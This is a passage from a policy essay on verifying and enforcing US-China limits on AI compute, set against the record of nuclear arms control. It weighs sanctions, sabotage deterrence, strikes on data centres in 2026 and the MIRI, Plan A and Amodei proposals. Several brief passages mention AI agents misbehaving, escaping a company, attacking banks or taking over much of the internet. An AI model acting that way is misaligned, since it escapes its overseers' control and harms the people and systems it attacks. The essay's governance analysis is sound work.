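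Small percentage errors matter more with such a large stock. An inventory of 53 million H100-equivalents that was 99.9% complete would miss 53,000. That is fewer than the roughly 79,000 a state would need to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year, but over 600 times the 80 needed for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time. Judging by the missing chips alone, about the accuracy that nuclear inspectors achieve could be enough for an agreement with a high compute ceiling, but one with a very low ceiling would require far greater accuracy.

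Hidden chips are less worrying than hidden plutonium. A state can bury plutonium for decades and still make a bomb with it, but chips wear out and, unless chip production has stopped, soon become obsolete.

Two features of advanced chips also help inspectors. Their supply is highly concentrated, and anyone breaking an agreement has to run them for weeks or months, with power and cooling, before they produce anything dangerous. By contrast, a government can keep missiles and plutonium hidden until it needs them.

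The most serious difference is the high commercial value of AI computing. Armies objected to losing missiles, but no private company lost customers as a result. Nuclear power companies did worry about competition during the NPT negotiations, and the nuclear-armed states helped reassure everyone else by accepting IAEA inspections at their own commercial plants. The United States and China could make a similar gesture by opening their own data centres to inspection first.

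### Whether AI is the kind of thing a treaty can count

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) raise the most fundamental objection to all these comparisons. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that states can count and cap. AI is a general-purpose capability, they argue, and what states really compete over is industrial: chips, factories, energy and skilled people. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and help with a cyberattack at noon, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. (They disclose that Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the section that contains this argument, with their editing.)

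*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can check, but nobody has a comparable test of whether an AI system will cause harm.

A compute agreement would count chips, which have serial numbers and need electricity. It would not need to count intelligence, which Dodge and Hochberg rightly say a treaty cannot do. They also say that GPU-hours do not lend themselves to inspections or ceilings, but inspectors can calculate an upper limit on GPU-hours by counting the chips and checking which have power. Harack and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic assumptions and still concluded that states could verify some AI agreements with existing hardware.

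Earlier treaties also limited general capabilities indirectly. The Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships rather than sea power as a whole, and the NPT tracks uranium rather than knowledge of physics. Both left gaps, and Japan's use of carriers at Pearl Harbor showed the naval one. A limit on AI chips would probably leave a wider gap, because better algorithms can make the same chips more dangerous every year. This is a good reason to doubt that a fixed cap would work for long, but a much weaker reason to doubt a halt that turns the chips off.

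### What the United States and China have done together

The United States and China have never agreed to inspected limits on their arsenals, but they have worked together on nuclear security. According to AFSA, the professional association of American diplomats, China's nuclear weapons establishment once welcomed American visitors to its most sensitive facilities. In the 1990s, weapons laboratories in the two countries collaborated on ways to guard and account for nuclear material. The programme collapsed after a US congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs. Joint research on AI verification could end the same way, so it would be safer to keep it well away from either side's best models.

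China and the United States also approach arms control differently. CISSM's *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019), from a research centre at the University of Maryland, explains that China has tended to value declarations of intent, rules of behaviour and self-restraint, while the United States has wanted numerical limits, detailed verification and openness about operations. Progress came when Chinese leaders believed other countries were moving towards their ideas, not when China caught up militarily or its experts learned to think like Americans.

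Shih and colleagues, the joint group of Chinese and Western researchers, also draw on past cooperation. They examine how to turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that each side can check, which could suit both habits. A promise not to train above a certain size, for example, is a rule of behaviour that inspectors can test. They think verification could widen the scope for cooperation on cross-border risks, and that more capable AI may call for more ambitious arrangements later.

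Nuclear verification grew in a similar way. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors, and the superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. Governments would at first have considered unannounced inspections an intolerable breach of sovereignty. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited AI inspection system that states can expand quickly. The drawback is time, since nuclear safeguards took more than three decades to go from research reactors to the Additional Protocol.

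China's smaller stock of chips may make it more reluctant to accept monitoring. Weisiger notes in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that monitoring is harder to combine with security when a country's forces are small. A list of China's sites would show an attacker where nearly all its AI chips are, and even a few inspections could reveal a large part of its stock.

Fear can change what governments will accept. Baker credits the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 with persuading leaders to negotiate seriously over nuclear weapons. Weisiger doubts that lesser scares, such as false alarms in early-warning systems, had much effect. If Weisiger is right, an AI incident that alarms only specialists may not be enough to persuade governments to negotiate.

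### Violations that nobody punished

Discovering a violation has often been easier than doing something about it. Dodge and Hochberg point out that other countries knew Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to enforce it. In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. Years of diplomacy followed, but North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. The NPT sets no penalties, and the IAEA can only report a serious case to the United Nations and leave the response to governments.

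The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), the conservative think tank that published Dodge and Hochberg's article, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to denounce violations because it wants to protect negotiations, and that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped.

The record of arms control is mixed. In 1983 American satellites found a huge Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The United States kept raising the issue, and in 1989 the Soviet Union admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. That took six years, however, and the radar was not yet working when the satellites found it. A state that discovered a secret AI cluster might have only months to act, so it would need to decide in advance how to respond.

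## Threats, sanctions and sabotage as ways to make a rival stop

If a rival refuses to halt or breaks an agreement, a state can resume its own AI work, cut off trade, sabotage the rival's projects or bomb its data centres. Threats of the milder responses are easier to believe but may not be enough to make the rival comply, and carrying out the harshest could start a war between nuclear powers. Threats are most likely to work when they back up an agreement the rival could accept even without them.

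### What makes a threat believable

In the 1960s the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that it is usually harder to make a rival do something than to deter it from doing something. A rival that switches off its data centres on demand has to give in publicly, while one warned not to restart data centres that inspectors have already sealed only has to leave things as they are. Threatening the same punishment should therefore work better after an agreement than before one.

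For a threat to work, the rival has to believe that the state making it would notice a violation, could carry out the punishment and would accept the consequences. The rival also has to believe that it would not be punished if it complied, because a government that expects sanctions whatever it does has no reason to make concessions to avoid them.

| Response | Harm to the rival | Cost to the state that responds | Why the rival may not believe it |
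|---|---|---|---|
| Resume AI development | It loses the benefit of mutual restraint | It joins a dangerous race | The state may fear the race more than the violation |
| Cut off chips and other trade | Its computing power grows more slowly | Lost sales and retaliation | Companies will lobby against it |
| Covert sabotage | Delays and failed training runs | Retaliation if the rival finds out | The state cannot show what it can do without giving it away |
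| Strikes on data centres | It loses sites for months or longer | A risk of war | Few leaders would risk nuclear war over an uncertain danger |

If a rival cheats on an agreement to halt AI development, the response that takes a state the least preparation is to resume its own development. But according to *Agreements Have a Clock*, the threat to do so deters cheating only while the state still has time to catch up, and only if it would rather race than wait. Otherwise the state has to threaten something else that its rival values.

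### Trade limits as a bargaining tool

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) assume that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. The obvious targets are chips, chipmaking machines and rented computing, which American export controls already partly restrict.

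The threat would work by making China's alternative to a deal worse. Suppose Beijing values winning the race at 1, losing it at 0, and a pacing deal at 0.3. If it thinks it has a 40% chance of winning, racing is worth 0.4 and it will refuse the deal. If tighter controls would cut that chance to 20%, racing would be worth only 0.2 and the deal would be the better choice. Washington could get the same result without a threat by offering terms worth more than 0.4 to Beijing, such as a ceiling that lets China catch up over time. If Goldstein and Salib's premise is right, Washington would probably have to make some concession of this sort, because a government that refuses second place in a treaty is unlikely to accept it under an embargo.

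American leverage is probably greatest now. According to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Chinese companies have reportedly ordered more than two million of Nvidia's H200s. Huawei will make about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, so if we leave aside smuggled and rented chips, refusing an order of that size would cut China's supply for the year by about 69%:

2 ÷ (2 + 0.88) ≈ 69%

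In Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario for China, Huawei could make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, and the same two million chips would be only 10–14% of the supply. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* calls China's chip production "severely constrained" and at least a generation behind, and recommends banning all sales of advanced AI chips. A total ban would leave Washington with few further chip restrictions to threaten, though Washington could still offer to lift the ban in return for a deal.

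It is also unclear how much the Chinese government minds losing American chips. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) claimed that China did not want them, but the reported orders suggest that Chinese companies do. Both could be true, since Beijing has reason to prefer that its companies buy from Huawei. In that case, an embargo would hurt the companies but help the government's industrial policy.

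Beijing may also doubt that Washington would carry out the threat. Chinese orders made up more than 20% of sales at Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm in 2022, according to Lawfare, so American companies would lobby hard against a cut-off. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse the US government of knowingly protecting loopholes that China can exploit. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* similarly criticizes the administration's 90-day tariff pauses, arguing that they are losing credibility as leverage. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, says the US has not yet chosen between making deals with China and enforcing controls firmly, and predicts something in between.

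China can retaliate, too. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for the strong magnets in electric motors, hard drives and missiles. When the United States reversed its ban on the H20 chip in 2025, Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* interpreted the decision partly as an implicit admission that Chinese pressure, including over raw materials, was effective. TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025) describes the two governments' October 2025 agreement as a freeze for a freeze, in which Washington suspended a rule extending its export controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese firms and Beijing paused its new restrictions on rare earths.

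That agreement is the best recent evidence about throttling, though it is mixed. Each government could hurt the other enough to make it back off, so China would probably answer an American threat with one of its own. But each did suspend its threat in return for the other doing the same, as a pacing deal would require. Both threats will weaken as China builds chip factories and other countries build rare-earth refineries, and neither side can be sure whose leverage will run out first.

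Sanctions have a modest record. In the best-known study, Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott counted about a third of cases as at least partly successful, but the political scientist Robert Pape thought that figure was far too high. Sanctions would be more likely to work against a smaller country that depended on both the United States and China for chips, provided the two acted together.

### Deterrence by sabotage

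Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the great powers already have a more forceful way to restrain each other. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they wrote the paper. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear attack in the Cold War. Their argument runs as follows:

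1. **A rival's superintelligence is a threat either way.** If its makers lose control of it, everyone is in danger. If they keep control, they could dominate every other state. Other states will therefore not sit and wait.
2. **The project is visible.** It needs a huge data centre, which satellites can see, and many staff, whom spies can watch.
3. **The data centre is vulnerable.** No current defence can protect a building above ground from hypersonic missiles. Putting it underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get at it.
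4. **Rivals have many ways to attack.** They could begin with espionage and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes are probably unnecessary.
5. **Each side knows all this.** A government that expects its rivals to disable the project before it is finished has little reason to start.

The result would be a stalemate, reached without long treaty negotiations. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary moratorium would succeed, because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and nobody could check for secret work. They do want inspections, and think the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand them. Inspectors could then show that a data centre was only serving customers, which would spare it from attack.

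The argument needs several things to be true at once. Suppose a rival has an 80% chance of noticing a forbidden project, a 50% chance of daring to attack it and a 90% chance of succeeding:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 36%

In the earlier example of a halt, a 32% chance of being stopped was enough to deter cheating when the gain from success was 0.7 and the loss from failure was 1.5. When the gain was 3, the chance had to be 67%, which here would require the rival to be about 93% likely to attack after noticing. A more decisive superintelligence would strengthen both the rivals' reason to attack and the builders' reason to take the risk.

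### Attacks on data centres in 2026

When Hendrycks and colleagues wrote, no army was known to have deliberately bombed a commercial data centre. By October 2026, Hall was describing attacks in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine as a new front in war (*Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*, 2026).

In the first attack, early on 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Iran justified the attacks by citing Amazon's work for the American armed forces. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reports that those forces used AWS to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence work. SMEX, a digital rights group in Beirut, recorded further damage in Bahrain in March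 and April, and CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) reports another attack there on 21 July.

UNN's *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the United States and Israel also attacked data centres in Tehran linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes on its Gulf data centers, AWS said it could not recover the data held only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. Its Bahrain region was still effectively offline, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. The strikes and the water used to fight the fires had damaged the buildings, and the strikes had also damaged their power supply. Cloud companies normally protect customers by keeping copies of their data at several nearby sites, but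 Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, notes that this failed because the attackers hit several sites at once. Most customers eventually moved to other regions.

Russian forces damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies in the two weeks after 23 September, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026). On 8 October a Ukrainian drone attack started a fire and completely shut down a site in Sasovo where the Russian technology company Yandex keeps two of its three supercomputers for training AI. This is the closest any documented attack has come to hitting AI training, but the data centre shares its grounds with a machine-tool plant, and it is unclear which one Ukraine was targeting. The more powerful of the two supercomputers has about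 1,600 Nvidia A100s, a chip one generation older than the H100, so it is far smaller than a frontier cluster.

Yandex moved work to its other sites, but its network connectivity still fell to about 70% of normal, as Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*. Within a day, a second strike disabled several modules of its Kaluga data centre. In a statement carried in Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026), the company could not say when it would repair either site. By 23 October, drones had hit five Russian sites, including one belonging to the bank Sber. Payments, navigation and cloud services kept failing, and experts quoted in Euronews's *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) said repairs could take months or years.

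These attacks strongly support the claim that data centres are vulnerable. Cheap drones put some of them out of action for over half a year, and an insurer told CNN that owners can do little to harden them against bombs. According to an analysis from Georgia Tech, data centres are large and fragile and have no air defences of their own. Iran fired thousands of missiles and drones at the Emirates and Bahrain, according to the same analysis, and only four struck data centres, which may have been chosen because they were easy targets.

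The attacks are much weaker evidence that sabotage could stop a country's AI development. The 86 sites in Epoch AI's explorer hold about 44% of the world's AI compute, an average of about 0.5% each, so destroying ten average sites would remove about 5%. A company that had kept a checkpoint elsewhere could resume its training run. Soliman (2026) argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* that Iran also failed in its wider aim of making investors hesitate. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* points out that most American and Chinese data centres are in their own countries, where only the most aggressive opponent would attack them.

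Ukraine hit data centres in Russia, a nuclear-armed state, without provoking a nuclear response. But the two countries had been at full-scale war for more than four years, and Russia had begun attacking Ukrainian data centres two weeks earlier. A Chinese missile strike on a data centre in Indiana in peacetime would be a far greater shock.

### Objections to deterrence by sabotage

States have not agreed on what counts as an intolerable AI project, whereas anyone can recognise a nuclear explosion. Companies improve their models in small steps, so a rival might never see one that clearly justified an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states publish an escalation ladder and distinguish destabilising projects from ordinary services. They worry most about fully autonomous AI research, rather than research in which AI assists, and this could serve as a red line. But AI already does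 a growing share of the leading companies' research, so a project could approach that line gradually and in private.

Data centres may also become harder to hit. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the Emirates are considering building underground. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals could sabotage such a site during its long construction or threaten something else the builder values. They also suggest that states agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences. These are good answers to bunkers, which are slow and conspicuous to build, but they are less convincing for training spread over many ordinary sites, where an attacker would have to disrupt the project's software or people instead of one building. Attacking a data centre would also not help once the model's weights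 had been copied somewhere safe.

The most serious danger of a strike is escalation. Suppose a state thinks a rival's project has a 20% chance of ending in disaster and that a strike has a 90% chance of stopping it. The strike would cut the risk of disaster by 18 percentage points, so if a war would be just as bad, attacking makes sense only if the chance of starting one is below 18%. A leader who puts the chance of disaster at 2% would need to be almost certain that a strike would not start a war. Commercial data centres also serve the armed forces, and *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (Axios, 2026) cites experts who say the Pentagon has little spare capacity to replace what it might lose in a war. Washington could easily take a strike on an AI project as the start of a wider attack.

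Hendrycks and colleagues hope to avoid this by relying on cyberattacks, building data centres far from cities and making each side's readiness to attack common knowledge. They note that training runs are hard to predict, which helps saboteurs hide their work. But a rival that mistakes sabotage for an accident won't learn that its next project will also fail, and it might mistake a real accident for sabotage. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, delayed Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran later enriched far more uranium than before.

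The threat could also encourage states to act early. If a strike has a 90% chance of success today but only 30% once the rival has moved its chips underground, a state that expects to need one will be tempted to strike now. The builder has reason to hide the project and finish quickly. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put more people and money into a secret nuclear weapons programme. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues, as Tan does, that a winner-takes-all race would push both sides to deploy unsafe systems regardless of the deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that inspections and a ban on fortified sites reduce the pressure. Those measures need substantial cooperation, so MAIM seems less of a substitute for a treaty than they suggest.

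Much of this remains guesswork. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists it as an open question whether China would sabotage American AI projects at all. The threat of sabotage probably makes an openly announced national push for superintelligence riskier, but it seems much less able to restrain private companies that advance a little every few months.

### When pressure helps and when it feeds the race

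Sanctions can make up for imperfect inspections. Take the example above with a gain of 3 and a loss of 1.5. If both sides also agree to cut off trade with a violator, at a cost to it of another 3, the required chance of detection falls from 67% to 40%:

3 ÷ (3 + 1.5 + 3) = 40%

Trade sanctions work only if the violator believes that trade will resume when it complies and that the other side would face the same penalty for the same violation. The penalty can then also reassure both governments, because each can see what its rival would lose by cheating.

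Pressure without a deal on offer tends to push a rival to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if talk of a race takes hold. An embargo that Beijing expected to be permanent would have the same effect and give it a reason to spend more on its own chips. Chinese officials may also see restraint as a trap. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts a conversation in Beijing in which its writer said that the United States and the Soviet Union took more than ten years after the Cuban missile crisis to start working together on nuclear risks. The writer's counterpart replied that this cooperation had turned out badly for Moscow.

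Washington would do better to state its terms before it tightens controls, and to say which controls it would lift in return. An agreement could set out what each side may do after a violation, starting with suspended chip sales and moving to wider trade measures if the violator still refuses inspectors. Governments can impose these measures within days and lift them if the accusation proves wrong. They cannot undo a missile strike, so it is a poor response to the ambiguous evidence that inspectors would usually have.

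## The draft agreements and where Washington and Beijing stand

Three detailed plans show how chip tracking, inspections and penalties might fit together. MIRI's draft treaty would ban frontier training until people knew how to make superintelligence safe, which might take decades. Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, would delay superintelligence by about ten years. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants companies in democracies to slow down while chip controls hold China back. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has adopted any of these plans. In September 2026 they agreed to talk about AI and set up a channel for incidents, but the agreement doesn't require either of them to give up any chips.

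### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues start with two members, the United States and China. Both would sit on an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and either could veto the decisions of a technical body that coordinates inspections. Other countries would need to join later, because Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between just the two powers would gain a couple of years. Taiwan, as the home of TSMC, would need a special arrangement. It is outside the NPT but lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites under an agreement that includes the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest copying this arrangement.

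Within 120 days, each member would have to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, declare it and bring it into a monitored site. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would count, so the rule would cover some university laboratories. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their current owners. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. Members would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

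The 120-day deadline looks optimistic for the smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues admit that housing them might first require building more data-centre space, and a new grid connection can take years. They also describe a staged version, in which sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents are declared in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. Intelligence agencies could probably keep up with this schedule, but it would give anyone cheating more time to hide small clusters.

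The 16-chip limit is meant to make forbidden training impractically slow on hardware that nobody monitors. At 40% utilisation:

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

10²² ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 million seconds ≈ 18 days

10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 156 million seconds ≈ 5 years

These totals are the draft's thresholds for monitoring and for a ban. Scher and colleagues give shorter times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast. Two years is not long for a treaty that might have to last for decades. By the same figures, ten such clusters working together could reach the ban threshold in about ten weeks, if the slow links between them caused no delay. The draft counts chips that share a job as one cluster wherever they are, but inspectors would have to discover the sharing.

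A developer planning a training run between the two limits would have to show inspectors its code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and get written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. A Chinese official could therefore stop a fairly small training run at an American university, and an American official could do the same in China. This may be the clause that both governments would find hardest to accept. The technical body could make exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars.

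Most data centres would keep running existing models. But according to MIRI's summary, a site must shut down if inspectors cannot verify what its chips are doing. The draft, read strictly, could require members to switch off many large sites until better verification tools exist.

Under the draft, a member accused of a violation would have five days to answer an inquiry, after which the Executive Council could demand more monitoring, the surrender of chips or sanctions. Because the Council works by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. Either could apparently block a short-notice inspection in the same way, since the Council approves those too.

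The draft partly makes up for this by letting each power use its own intelligence services and act on its own. Members could respond to credible evidence of a superintelligence project, inside or outside the treaty, with trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans. As a last resort, they could launch a narrow cyber or military attack on the site. They would have to explain their reasons publicly, limit the harm to others and stop once the forbidden work had stopped. The final guarantee between the two main members is therefore much the same as in MAIM, with the same danger of escalation.

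The treaty has no end date, though members would review it every three years. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could lift the restrictions once researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They would also want strong controls on misuse, a cautious development project under global monitoring, and agreement among experts that the alignment methods would work on superintelligence.

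Critics can fairly object that this asks a very large sacrifice of governments that do not want to make it. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government is currently worried enough. They answer that even a 10% chance of human extinction would far exceed the risk societies accept from nuclear power or any other industry, and that political will can appear quickly after a crisis. They also think waiting would make the task harder, because once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to control inference too.

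The length of the halt is harder to defend than its timing. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of, say, five years might reduce the risk substantially, but doubt that it would be enough. They do not want to rely on AI systems to speed up alignment research, because early systems may be unable to solve the problem or may not be trustworthy. These doubts are a reason to prepare for a long halt, which leaders could still shorten later. But a government that puts the danger at 10% also has to ask how much of it the treaty would remove. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of someone else's secret project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

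### Plan A

Plan A allows much more AI development. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents it as a detailed story in which the American and Chinese governments act to postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The story is a recommendation rather than a forecast. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* rejects a complete and permanent pause, which it calls Plan S, and favors continuing research on aligning and controlling AI during the slowdown. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Semafor.

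At the centre of the plan is a system of AI regulation that the two countries would run jointly, with each inspecting the other. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, audited sites called "whitesites" would hold at least 98.5% of China's chips. China has received about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022, so if this standard applied to the stock at the end of 2026, the chips outside these sites could number up to:

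53 million × 10% × 1.5% ≈ 80,000 H100-equivalents

That is almost exactly what a violator would need to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year. The search would be remarkably good by the standards of arms control, but it would still miss slightly too many chips if all the missing ones were in one place.

Chip factories, the companies that buy from them and the data centres that house the chips would have to register with the government and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell chips. Eventually, the chips would carry software that lets either Washington or Beijing stop them from running at any time. If both sides used this power, the United States would lose more than China because it has far more chips.

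Some critics see these rules as the start of a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares them to the ordinary rules for products such as eggs and milk. The comparison is reasonable for chips, since hardly anybody owns a data centre. It would not work for MIRI's restrictions on research, which would require governments to watch people as well as machines.

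A bigger problem is that Plan A assumes the political change it needs. Friedman points out that its authors individually put the chance of it happening at only 3–15%. They also think a breakdown within ten years is about as likely as not. If the first estimate covers only whether governments sign, the chance that they sign and the agreement then stays in good shape for a decade is about 2–8%. The AI Futures Project replies that Plan A describes what governments should do and is plausible enough to aim for. This is fair, because a plan with poor odds may still be better than the alternatives. But poor odds make the consequences of failure more important, and Plan A would leave both countries with far more chips than they started with.

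The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the agreement contains very little that the two sides have agreed on. In one scene, the two governments argue about a risky way of training AI until Xi Jinping accepts a ban on condition that the United States does the same. In general, a practice is banned if most nations, weighted by their bargaining power, think it unsafe. The essay calls this a way for strong countries to use force with better information, and anticipates the reply that the proposal is meant to be no more than that.

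That reply has some merit. Arms control has always reflected power, which is why the Washington Naval Treaty gave Japan a smaller fleet. But the treaty also set a numerical limit for each country, so a rival could tell when one had exceeded it. Compliance would be much harder to check under a rule that changes with each round of bargaining, and a government could easily be honest about its training methods while refusing to change them.

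### Amodei's plan to slow down and stay ahead

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed slowing AI development without stopping it. "Pacing" here means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and letting outsiders confirm that they have done so. Amodei gave two reasons for changing position. AI had begun to speed up AI research considerably since the summer, and the July incident at OpenAI had shown what a group of misbehaving agents might do. Amodei feared that a more capable group could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

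Amodei thinks that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Today's models are much more informative, so an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. The plan has three steps:

1. **Evaluators inside the companies.** Each frontier developer gives outside experts the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
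2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development, with help from governments where the law would otherwise stand in the way.
3. **Coordination with China.** Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones as far as they can verify it.

Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law for frontier developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and resident evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI could improve itself, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. The essay called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

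If the United States is six months ahead, as Scher and colleagues estimate, two or three waits of this length would use up its lead unless China slowed down too. This is why the plan depends so heavily on chip controls. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the September essay called for Washington to bar sales to China of powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them. The essay also called for a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. The American rule that took effect on 19 November covers much of the last of these. Anthropic has separately argued that export controls helped to create the democracies' large lead in compute.

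The plan's treatment of China is also its main weakness as a route to a mutual agreement. Amodei accepts that slowing AI worldwide will require Chinese cooperation, but would keep the chip controls in place while seeking it. Washington would be asking Beijing to slow down without offering chips in return. Amodei would reply that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, so the controls are worth keeping even if China refuses. But if Washington keeps the controls as insurance against that lead, it cannot also offer to lift them in a negotiation.

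The domestic objection is that the plan suits Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. The November essay partly answers this by proposing laws that would bind Anthropic too. A limit on speed can still favour whoever is ahead when it begins, so it would be important for someone other than the leading companies to write the details.

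The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) reported that Amodei went further in December, calling for a "truly global, verifiable pause" that would include China, and that Beijing responded. The call is partly consistent with his November position, because a pause that every major country verifiably kept would remove the objection that authoritarian states would get ahead. His other November argument, that AI brings great benefits, would still count against a long pause.

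### What the September summit produced

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September. The White House's account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a communication channel for "SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the phrase does not mean the leaders discussed machines far smarter than people. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares this text with the one from China's State Council, which is nearly identical but uses "AI" throughout. Both texts schedule the next exchange for November.

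A channel for incidents could be very useful. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and began attacking Chinese banks, Washington could explain what had happened before Beijing mistook the attack for an act of war. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

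But neither text on AI mentions a limit on chips, data centres or training runs. A government can report every incident promptly and still double its computing power each year. The channel gives neither side a right to inspect anything, and it does not commit them to cutting capacity or even to negotiating a cut.

The Cold War offers some guide to what may follow. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and later that year agreed to ban all nuclear tests except those underground. They did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972. The test ban was easier because each side could detect most violations from outside the other's territory. AI training can't be detected that reliably from abroad unless it is fairly large.

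### What each government says about slowing down

Trump's public position is that the United States should win. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said on 13 September (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei has pointed out that the accord also favours steps similar to resident evaluators, which could help later if a treaty needed people who already knew how the companies worked.

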